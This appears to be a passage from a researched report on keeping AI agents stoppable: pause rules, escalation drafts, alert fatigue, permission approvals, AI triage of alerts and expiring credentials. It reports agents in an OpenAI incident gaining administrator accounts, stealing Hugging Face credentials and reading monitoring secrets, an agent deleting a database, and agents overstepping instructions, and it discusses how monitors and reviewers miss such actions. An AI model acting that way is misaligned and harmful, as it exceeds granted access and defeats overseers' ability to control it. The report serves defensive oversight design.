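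The monitoring is compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a more powerful model then unreleased, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

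The rule's main improvement is that responders now need evidence to let a run continue. If the 27 June alert had counted as one of the most severe, the new rule would have called for a pause, because the on-call staff had investigated the alert and found it was genuine. The rule also means that a junior responder no longer has to persuade senior colleagues that a stop is worth the cost.

Thirty minutes is a long time for an agent, though, and the full delay can be longer. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, so an hour could pass before a pause. The table compares both figures with the times in OpenAI's technical report. It assumes that the clock starts at the first event in each row and that responders use all the time they have.

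| First event (UTC) | Later event | Gap | Pause after 30 minutes | Pause after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15: agents exploit a flaw to get an administrator token | 20:37: they have created two administrator accounts | 22 min | Too late | Too late |
| 11 July, 04:35: an agent uploads a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face | 05:04: Hugging Face's live credentials are on the agents' message board | 29 min | One minute too late | Too late |
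| 11 July, 16:07: agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | 17:58: they have collected cloud credentials from several servers | 1 h 51 min | In time | In time |
| 19 July, 12:03: OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 14:43: agents have read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min | In time | In time |

So the rule would have worked well against the slower stages of the attack but failed against the quickest. If OpenAI had paused the run at 05:05 on 11 July, the credentials would already have been on the message board, but the pause would still have stopped the agents from running their first command on Hugging Face's servers eleven hours later. Neither deadline would have helped against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

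There is a good case for pausing an evaluation as soon as a severe alert arrives and using the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume. OpenAI can repeat a test, so a needless pause wastes some computing time and delays the result. An operator whose agents do work that is dangerous to interrupt has more reason to investigate first, but it should still base its deadline on how soon harm could occur rather than copy OpenAI's 30 minutes.

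The rule works only if the alert arrives. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and Forlini points to research, some of it by scientists at Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI is working on ways to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

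### A proposed standard for escalation

OpenAI's rule applies to work that continues while people investigate. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent stops first and waits for an answer. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

In the draft, a separate control program sits between the agent and whatever the agent can change. The program puts the agent's session into a "pending" state when a policy requires approval, the agent reports that it is unsure, or a measurement crosses a threshold. Until a person decides, the program blocks every change the agent tries to make, including changes it would normally allow. The agent can still read information and plan, but it can't opt out of the pause because the control program enforces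 it.

The program then sends a request to the first person on an ordered list, describing what the agent wanted to do and the state of its work. That person can approve the action, approve it with limits, choose a different action, end the session or ask for more time. They can also authorise more budget if the agent has run out.

Each person has at least 60 seconds to answer. After that, the program normally moves down the list and must notify the next person within 30 seconds. If the program cannot deliver a message, it moves on at once. When everyone on the list has run out of time, the program suspends the work, unless the operator chose beforehand to have it end the session instead.

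With three people and the shortest deadlines, the list runs out in at most four minutes. With five-minute deadlines, it takes up to 16 minutes, or 31 if all three people ask for the longest extension the draft allows. These delays are much less harmful than in an ordinary paging chain because the agent cannot change anything in the meantime. At the mail-order company, a customer would wait longer for a refund, which is far less harmful than issuing 900 wrong refunds.

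The design has weaknesses as an emergency stop. It pages someone only when something triggers the pending state, which a fault may not do. A pause generally covers one session, so if twenty agents share a fault, pausing one may leave the other nineteen working. The program also accepts decisions only from people on the list, who must sign them with a registered digital key. This keeps out impostors, but it also keeps out a night supervisor whom nobody added to the list.

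The draft also makes it harder to stop an agent than to let it continue. The program won't let a person end a session without a written explanation that includes a safety reason, but it requires an explanation for approving an action only in some high-stakes cases. It checks only that the explanation exists, so a word or two would be enough, and the agent is already paused while the person types. Still, someone who has just woken up should be able to end a session with one tap and explain why later.

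The draft is not binding. Tom Sato, who works for MyAuberge, submitted it as an individual. When Sato filed the June version, the IETF's record listed no publication stream and no responsible area director, so no part of the organisation had taken it on. The seventh version, dated 5 September 2026, expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The text is still unsettled. The fifth version omitted several sections, including the rules on timeouts, the sixth restored them, and the current version gives the control program two different full names. An operator can borrow the idea of pausing before paging, but a supplier that advertises compliance with an "IETF standard" for escalation is overstating the draft's status.

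### When the tools fail with everything else

At 15:39 UTC on 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for six to seven hours. It was 8:39 on a Monday morning in California, so the people who would normally fix the problem were awake. They had the authority to act but had lost the ability to do so.

During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the capacity of Facebook's internal network disconnected all its data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. According to Communications of the ACM, the servers that direct other computers to Facebook could then no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes the rest of the internet used to find them. This made the servers unreachable even though they were still running.

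The failure also disabled the systems needed to fix it. Data Center Dynamics reports that Facebook employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login, which ran on its own systems. BTW Media notes that engineers also lost their "out-of-band" access, a separate connection meant for emergencies, and had to restore service on site. Adding more responders to the chain would not have helped, because they would all have depended on the network that had failed.

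In Facebook's account of the outage, Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure, credited earlier drills with helping staff restore services without overloading them. But the company had never rehearsed losing the whole internal network, so no drill had exposed how much the repair tools depended on it.

An operator of AI agents can look for the same weakness by checking what each step of stopping them depends on. The paging service should not run on the same cloud account as the agents. At least one route to the stop control should work when the company's normal login does not. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, warns against keeping emergency instructions in a wiki that depends on the failed system and recommends copies that on-call staff can read offline. A printed card in the warehouse office with the phone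 numbers and the steps for stopping the agents costs almost nothing.

Agents can also cause a shared failure. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. An agent that can edit the rota, silence an alert or change a responder's phone number could stop the chain from reaching anyone, however long it is. It could even do this by accident while tidying old records. The agents' accounts should therefore have no access to the paging system.

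### Practising a stop

AWS recommends walking through the emergency instructions as a table-top exercise every three months and carrying them out in full on a copy of the system every six months. Google runs a company-wide disaster exercise every year that lasts several days, and its teams act out past incidents in sessions called "Wheel of Misfortune". To keep engineers in practice, Google also wants each of them on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people otherwise discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. European rules for algorithmic trading already require firms to test their out-of-hours contact procedures.

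These exercises leave out the hardest part, which is waking someone who is not expecting it. An operator should tell its staff that test pages will come at night, but not when. Each test should measure how long the responder takes to acknowledge the page, log in and identify the right agent. Some tests should continue after the first person answers, so that the second and third get practice too. Because these tests interrupt sleep, nobody should have more than a few a year, and anyone woken by one should get a late start the next morning.

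The company should also stop a live agent at least twice a year. A test copy may have different keys, a different scheduler or no sub-agents, so a stop that works on the copy may fail on the live agent. The mail-order company could pick one of its 12 complaint agents at a quiet hour and have the supervisor stop it using the printed card. Staff would then check that its sub-agents had stopped, that the payment service refused its keys, and that no scheduler had started it again ten minutes later. Stopping one agent should cost less than the $400 estimated earlier for a needless stop of the whole group. A hospital could do the same on one ward, with the paper dose lists ready and extra staff on duty.

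Operators can also use drills to replace the invented figures in the chain calculation with measured ones, but this takes more tests than most people expect. To be 95 per cent confident that a paging service fails less than 2 per cent of the time, an operator needs about 150 tests in a row without a failure. A silent automatic test every day would reach that number in five months without waking anybody. Responders are harder to measure because an operator can't wake someone 150 times for practice. Someone who misses 10 per cent of pages still has a 35 per cent chance of answering ten in a row, so a perfect record over ten night drills doesn't justify removing the second person from the chain.

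## Keeping alerts few enough to be read

Night drills show whether an alert reaches somebody, but not whether she will take it seriously after 199 false ones that day. Even if she is awake, at her desk and authorised to act, she may be no more use than an overseer who is asleep. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that people rarely ask whether anyone could properly oversee a given system at all.

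Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they become more frequent, especially when many are false. People can stop responding for reasons other than tiredness, so rest may not solve the problem.

### Why a watching person misses things

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, volunteers worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. Most volunteers responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Someone who did the same with an alarm that was right 2 per cent of the time would ignore 98 per cent of the real emergencies, because she could not tell true alarms from false ones without checking.

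Attention also fades over a long watch, even when there are no false alarms. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators who missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second.

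Even a rested observer tends to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 per cent, largely because they gave up looking sooner.

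Someone who watches AI agents faces all of these problems at once. Cutting false alarms should make her trust the alerts more, and it makes real ones a larger share of those she reads. But it does little for her after two hours of staring at a screen, when she needs a break.

### Overrides and alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest experience of the problem, because their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at a San Francisco hospital received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. He had a seizure but survived. A doctor and a pharmacist had each dismissed an overdose warning, according to Robert Wachter, a physician there who later wrote a book about medical computing.

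Doctors override between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). To find out why, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

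Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. On that estimate, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague is about a third as likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so being busy does not explain the result.

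If people ignore alerts because they grow used to them, their response to a new alert should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and saw that pattern in only one, a flu vaccination reminder, where response probably declined because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians may therefore respond less to a reminder because it gives them no new information, rather than because they have seen it too often. However, another study they cite found that doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Ancker's study was also observational, and nobody checked how many of the overrides were medically correct.

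Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than prescribing software. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the San Francisco hospital for 31 days in 2013. The monitors of 461 patients generated more than 2.5 million alarms, of which about 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

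Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that they responded more slowly when more alarms in the preceding two hours had needed no action. The nurses may have learned to disregard alarms, although a nurse whose monitors keep sounding may also have more to do. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, British nurses who received more than 20 software alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than colleagues who received fewer than ten. Such self-reports can mislead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said they felt little fatigue because they did not rely on the alerts at all.

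If too many alerts cause the problem, removing some should improve the response to the others. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists' override rate at one children's hospital fell from 93 to 86 per cent after staff retired irrelevant alerts. The share of alerts accepted therefore doubled, from 7 to 14 per cent, but this could have happened without anyone reading more carefully. If the hospital had deleted 50 ignored alerts from every 100, pharmacists would still have accepted seven of the remaining 50, which is 14 per cent.

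A better comparison looks at the same kind of alert in both conditions, as Marilyn Paterno and colleagues did in 2009 with two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital interrupted doctors for every interaction. The other showed minor ones without interrupting, interrupted for moderate ones and blocked the most dangerous orders. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of the moderate warnings at the hospital that ranked its alerts and 10 per cent at the one that didn't. Removing useless alerts from the count cannot explain that gap, because both rates cover only moderate warnings, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

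### Why a good monitor still raises mostly false alerts

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and 0.5 per cent of the others. It will raise about 509 alerts a day, of which nine are real. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, checking them all will take about 254 hours a day, which would occupy 32 people for a full eight-hour day.

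Only 1.8 per cent of those alerts are real, although the monitor classifies more than 99 per cent of sessions correctly. If *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When only one session in 10,000 is harmful, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless *f* is about that small too.

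| Monitor | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 254 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% | 255 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 9.5 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 6 | 10 | 38% | 8 |

Catching every harmful session barely changes the workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent reduces it from 32 people to just over one, and nearly half of the alerts are then real.

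A monitor that raises fewer alerts usually misses more harmful sessions, as in the last row, but it can still help a reviewer find more of them. Someone with eight hours a day can check 16 alerts. If she picks them at random from the 509 that the first monitor raises, she will find about two harmful sessions a week. If she checks all 16 from the last monitor, she can find six a day, even though that monitor misses four in ten. The operator of the first monitor might still believe it is better protected, because it compares how many harmful sessions the monitors flag rather than how many a person reviews.

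Computer security teams have faced this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces the idea to work by Stefan Axelsson and still counts the problem among the main causes of alert fatigue. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single monitoring tool at one company. That is about 90 an hour around the clock, and the company ran other tools as well.

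Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security analysts for a 2022 paper and found that in many false alerts, the software had correctly detected something unusual, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Agents are likely to cause many alerts of this sort. For example, an agent that issues 300 refunds in an hour may be malfunctioning, or it may be correctly handling a product recall.

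### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Each request works like an alert that someone has to answer, and nearly all concern something harmless. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 per cent.

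A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful person would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

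A safeguard that stops one obviously dangerous command in seven is very weak, even allowing for two reasons to be cautious about the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests. The experiment cannot show whether the decline within sessions came from fading attention or from learning that the requests were always harmless.

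People catch more threats when threats are common. Alex Wauters, a software developer, made a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, and analysed 409,000 decisions from it in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026). The average player caught two threats in three, but about 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is therefore loose, although the difference is in the direction we would expect from Wolfe's X-ray experiment.

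Some users respond to constant requests by switching them off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, approving a request to run a script authorises whatever the script contains.

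Tools that learn from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that participants clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. A tool that treated those clicks as signs of trust would give the agent more freedom because the user was tired.

Reducing the number of requests can let more unwanted actions through. In a controlled study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.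 The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with them.

The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules. Eighteen requests are too few to exhaust anyone, so the study provides little evidence about how a reviewer would handle the two-hundredth. But it does suggest that even when requests are few, each one has to help the user judge whether the action belongs to the task.

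How many requests are too many depends on the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When that number was 50, sending all 125 test actions for approval let through 39 per cent of the dangerous ones, while sending 72 per cent of the actions let through 22 per cent. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability. The simulation still shows how much an operator would need to know about its own reviewers to choose a sensible number of requests.

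The kind of question matters as well. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, against 3 per cent of individual requests. This may just be because a plan gives them more to disagree with. But a plan also comes before the work starts and concerns something they care about, so an operator whose staff have little attention to give would probably do well to have them review plans.

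### Many agents that share one person

One person may supervise several agents, each sending its own questions. Managers call the number of people one manager can supervise the "span of control". In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents one person can supervise without becoming excessively tired or making mistakes too often.

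*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) takes up a narrower problem. It models a group of agents, each of which has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing information or do work that does not need it. It can also ask the person all the agents share and carry on while it waits. In any period, that person is free with probability *a* and answers at most one question. Delays, searches, questions and answers each have a cost, and the aim is to minimize the total.

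Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the records hold the answer, and a 50 per cent chance that one search finds it if they do, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure and 14 per cent after two, so at some point the agent should ask instead of searching again. An agent with other work left should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply. An operator that judges its agents by how few questions they ask may therefore be slowing them down.

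Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each question separately always puts the questions in the best order. In one of the paper's examples, agent A has an urgent task and will probably find its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and probably won't. The person should answer A first. But if agent C joins with a question that only a person can answer, she should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free to answer C.

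Finding the exact best order takes too long with many agents, so the paper proposes a shortcut. It calculates what each task would cost if its agent had a person to itself, then adds the extra cost of sharing one person for each pair of tasks. If two agents can only wait, and their delays cost *w*₁ and *w*₂ per period, the extra cost is the smaller delay cost divided by *a*. With a manager who is free half the time (*a* = 0.5) and delay costs of 4 and 1, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2.

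In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method's cost was on average 0.07 per cent higher than that of the best possible plan. It was 18 to 31 per cent lower than the cost of three simple rules, such as always asking the most urgent question. The method's advantage over one that ignores sharing grew with the number of tasks, reaching 12 per cent for 48 tasks. A further test used real language-model agents that chose suppliers. When the person was seldom free and searching had a high cost, the method saved 11 per cent over the one that ignores sharing, though there were only ten runs and the saving varied widely among them.

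The person in this model never tires or gives a wrong answer. The method can therefore shorten an overseer's queue, but it doesn't show whether her fortieth answer will be as careful as her first. It also covers only agents that can detect when they need help, and a malfunctioning refund agent would not ask for it.

### Grouping, ranking and capping alerts

The easiest remedy is to stop sending the same alert twice. In Ancker's study, clinicians who dismissed a reminder also dismissed 88 per cent of its repeats for the same patient. If twenty agents develop the same fault, the overseer should receive one alert that lists all twenty.

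Grouping can also combine weak signs into a strong one, which security teams call risk-based alerting. Uetz and colleagues tested it on eight collections of alerts, mostly from test networks with staged attacks. They ranked an alert higher if it was severe, rare or irregular, or if many alerts or many different kinds of alert had concerned the same machine at about the same time. A randomly chosen real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when ranking by severity alone and 50 per cent by chance.

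An alert triggered by several different kinds of suspicious action might have worked well at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents took such actions within about two hours. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need a separate block or their own alert.

Severity tiers keep minor alerts from interrupting anyone. The mail-order company could page its engineer about unexpected payments, list odd wording in emails for review in the morning, and only record slow replies. Someone has to assign the tiers beforehand and will sometimes be wrong. Automatically blocking every action in the top tier is also risky. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, doctors dropped orders for two interacting drugs 57 per cent of the time when they faced a near-total block, compared with 14 per cent when they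 saw an ordinary warning. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

An alert budget limits alerts to the number that people can properly check, much as Google limits incidents per shift. The team adjusts the monitor to fit. If the team can check 16 alerts a day, it reads the 16 highest-ranked and leaves the rest unread, which means missing some harmful sessions. An attacker could also try to use up the budget with harmless alerts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. When alerts suddenly exceed the budget, someone should be paged about the surge itself.

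Teams that are over their alert budget often add exceptions to silence the noisiest rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate in security teams' detection rules and persist. The mail-order company might mute its refund alert for the December returns rush and discover in March that it is still muted. Every exception should have a named owner and an end date.

### Breaks and planted alerts

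None of this helps an overseer whose attention has faded, but shorter shifts at the screen do. Under European aviation rules, airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do other work for at least ten minutes. Using the same pattern for overseers who watch a live screen would require 50% more people. An operator that can't afford the extra people should page overseers instead of relying on them to watch a screen.

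Real threats are rare, so airports also insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images. This gives screeners more targets to find and lets the airport measure how many they miss. An operator of AI agents could plant two or three realistic false alerts a day among the real ones, and tell the overseer that an alert was planted as soon as she has dealt with it. This adds to the number she must read, so it makes sense only once the total is small. The planted alerts also have to vary, or she will learn to recognise them.

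### Giving the first look to another model

Letting a second AI system check the alerts and pass on only the serious ones reduces the load most. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system of this kind that replaces most permission requests. A fast filter checks each risky action and errs towards blocking it. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged by reasoning about the action.

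On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two steps together flagged 0.4 per cent. But in a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6 per cent and the two steps together missed 17 per cent. These miss rates are rough because there were so few cases, but the full system clearly let more through.

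Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would be too high if every flag went to a person. In a session with 50 checked actions, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 18 per cent if the errors were independent. Claude Code instead tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets the agent look for a safer way. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms delay the agent by a few seconds without interrupting the user.

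The system compares well with tired people. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its 1,053 testers, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. A careful person might still do better, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful review of high-stakes infrastructure with the system.

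An operator that adopts AI triage also has to trust the second model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. That system never sees the agent's messages, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. But if the same developer made both models, they may share blind spots, and the second could approve the first's mistakes.

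Checking a few of the dismissed alerts by hand is a weak test of whether the second model dismisses real ones. Suppose it dismisses 490 alerts a day, one of which is real. Someone who reads ten of them at random each day will find a real one about once every seven weeks. Planted cases reveal mistakes much faster, because the operator knows the right answer in advance. The operator could give the second model 100 known examples of harmful behaviour each week and count how many it passes on. It could then remove all but a few of those before they reach the person who reads the alerts, so that she has little extra to read.

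## Making permission to run expire

A model or a tired person screening alerts will sometimes dismiss a real one. The agent then keeps running, because operators commonly give an agent permission once and it lasts until somebody revokes it. To revoke it, someone must be awake to notice the problem, be able to reach the controls, and find every key the agent holds.

The operator can also grant an agent permission to run for a set time, after which it must stop unless someone renews the permission. An overseer who is asleep, unconscious or on a flight doesn't renew it, so the agent stops without anyone having to find out what happened to her. The disadvantage is that someone has to keep renewing it on the many nights when nothing is wrong.

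### How a lease works

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed this kind of permission for computers that share files. A workstation keeps its own copy of a file from a central server because reading the copy is faster, but the copy becomes outdated if someone else changes the original. So when the server sends the file, it grants the workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval. During the lease, the workstation can read its copy without asking the server. After that, it must ask for an extension, and it gets the new version if the file has changed.

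If the workstation crashes, the server doesn't have to reach it and can allow the change once the lease runs out, which takes at most ten seconds. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of the Andrew file system, which in effect granted endless leases and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If the connection failed, a workstation could go on using outdated data undetected, so Andrew's workstations checked with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. An agent that keeps its payment key until someone revokes it has the same weakness, and usually there is no regular check to limit it.

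The server and the holder time the lease on different clocks, so the holder has to stop a little early. It can rely on the lease for *t* − *m* − *ε*, where *t* is the term the server grants, *m* is the time the message takes to arrive and be processed, and *ε* is the allowance for clocks that disagree. With a five-minute lease, a two-second delay and a five-second allowance, that is 4 minutes 53 seconds. A fast clock at the server or a slow one at the holder is dangerous, because the lease may expire at the server while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

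Services that check temporary keys often err on the unsafe side by accepting keys after they expire. The standard for JSON Web Tokens, a common format for such keys, allows this for a short time, usually no more than a few minutes. With a leeway of two minutes, a five-minute key works for seven minutes, so an agent that takes 30 actions a minute could take 210 actions instead of 150.

In their work on file caches, Gray and Cheriton assume that machines may crash or lose messages but will otherwise follow the rules. A malfunctioning agent might not, so the payment service has to refuse the expired key rather than rely only on the agent's own program to enforce the lease.

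### Heartbeats, watchdogs and short-lived keys

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A watchdog timer counts down and restarts or halts a machine unless the software resets it in time. In May 1994 a software fault on the American lunar probe Clementine left a thruster firing for 11 minutes, until the fuel ran out. According to Jack Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, the computer had a watchdog timer, but the developers had not used it.

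These devices normally check the machine, but a refund agent can send a regular heartbeat while paying thousands of unwarranted refunds. A device that guards against an overseer's absence must get its signal from the overseer, which makes it a dead-man device.

Short-lived credentials stop an agent when its overseer fails to confirm that it may continue. The mail-order company could run a small service that issues payment keys valid for five minutes. The agent's program requests a new key before the old one expires, and the service issues it only if the overseer has confirmed within the last 30 minutes that the agents may continue. The last key should expire when those 30 minutes end. Otherwise, a key issued just before then could let the agent run for up to 35 minutes after she last confirmed.

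Separating the two intervals keeps the keys short-lived without asking a person to act every five minutes. It also makes revocation easier. Anyone with stop authority can take an agent off the service's list, and every copy of its key, including copies nobody knew about, stops working within five minutes plus any leeway. Similarly, Gray and Cheriton suggest that for widely shared files, the server can leave a file out of its next round of extensions instead of contacting every workstation.

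### How long the lease should be

At 30 actions a minute, an AI system can take up to 1,800 actions after the overseer drops out if it has a 60-minute lease, and up to 150 if it has a 5-minute lease. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, about 14 of the actions under the longer lease would be irreversible, compared with about one under the shorter lease. But the overseer would have to confirm the 5-minute lease 96 times in an eight-hour night, compared with eight times for the 60-minute lease.

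An operator can choose the length of a lease by roughly estimating, in money, the cost of confirmations and the damage an agent could do before the lease expires. Let *L* be the length of the lease in minutes and *c* the cost of one confirmation. Let *p* be the chance that, on a given night, the overseer drops out while an agent is already doing unnoticed damage, and *d* the damage per minute. On average she drops out halfway through a lease, so the expected cost of an eight-hour night is 480*c*/*L* + *pdL*/2. This is lowest when *L* = √(960*c*/(*pd*)).

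Suppose a confirmation costs 50 cents of someone's time and *p* is one night in 100. The earlier figure of $20,000 for a night of false refunds comes to about $42 a minute. The best lease length is then about 34 minutes.

| Lease | Confirmations in eight hours | Most actions after the overseer drops out | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | 1,800 | $17 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 900 | $14 |
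| 15 minutes | 32 | 450 | $19 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 150 | $49 |

The cost changes little for leases between 15 and 60 minutes, so the company doesn't need exact figures. If the agent could do damage 100 times as fast, the best lease would be only ten times shorter, because it shrinks with the square root of the damage rate. A lease of about three and a half minutes would require around 140 confirmations a night, too many for anyone to read carefully. An operator in that position should take away some of the agent's powers instead. No practical lease would have been short enough to save PocketOS's database.

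These figures leave out confirmations that an attentive overseer misses. If she misses one in 100, a 5-minute lease will lapse needlessly on 62 per cent of nights, and a 60-minute lease on 8 per cent. If a warning light before the lease ends catches nine in ten of the confirmations she would otherwise miss, and a buzzer then catches nine in ten of the rest, even the 5-minute lease will lapse needlessly on only about one night in 100.

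A time limit alone also works only if the agent keeps a steady pace. If a fault speeds it up to 300 actions a minute, a 5-minute lease allows 1,500 actions. The lease should also end once the agent has taken a set number of actions or spent a set amount of money.

Such a limit matters most when everyone is asleep. The mail-order company has a warehouse supervisor awake at night, whom it can ask to confirm every 30 minutes, with one confirmation covering all 17 complaint and stock agents. A company with no night shift would have to wake someone 16 times in eight hours, so it would do better to grant one lease until morning with a low ceiling on refunds. The ceiling should be low because an agent at full speed could take 14,400 actions in that time.

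### A pedal that a dead man could hold down

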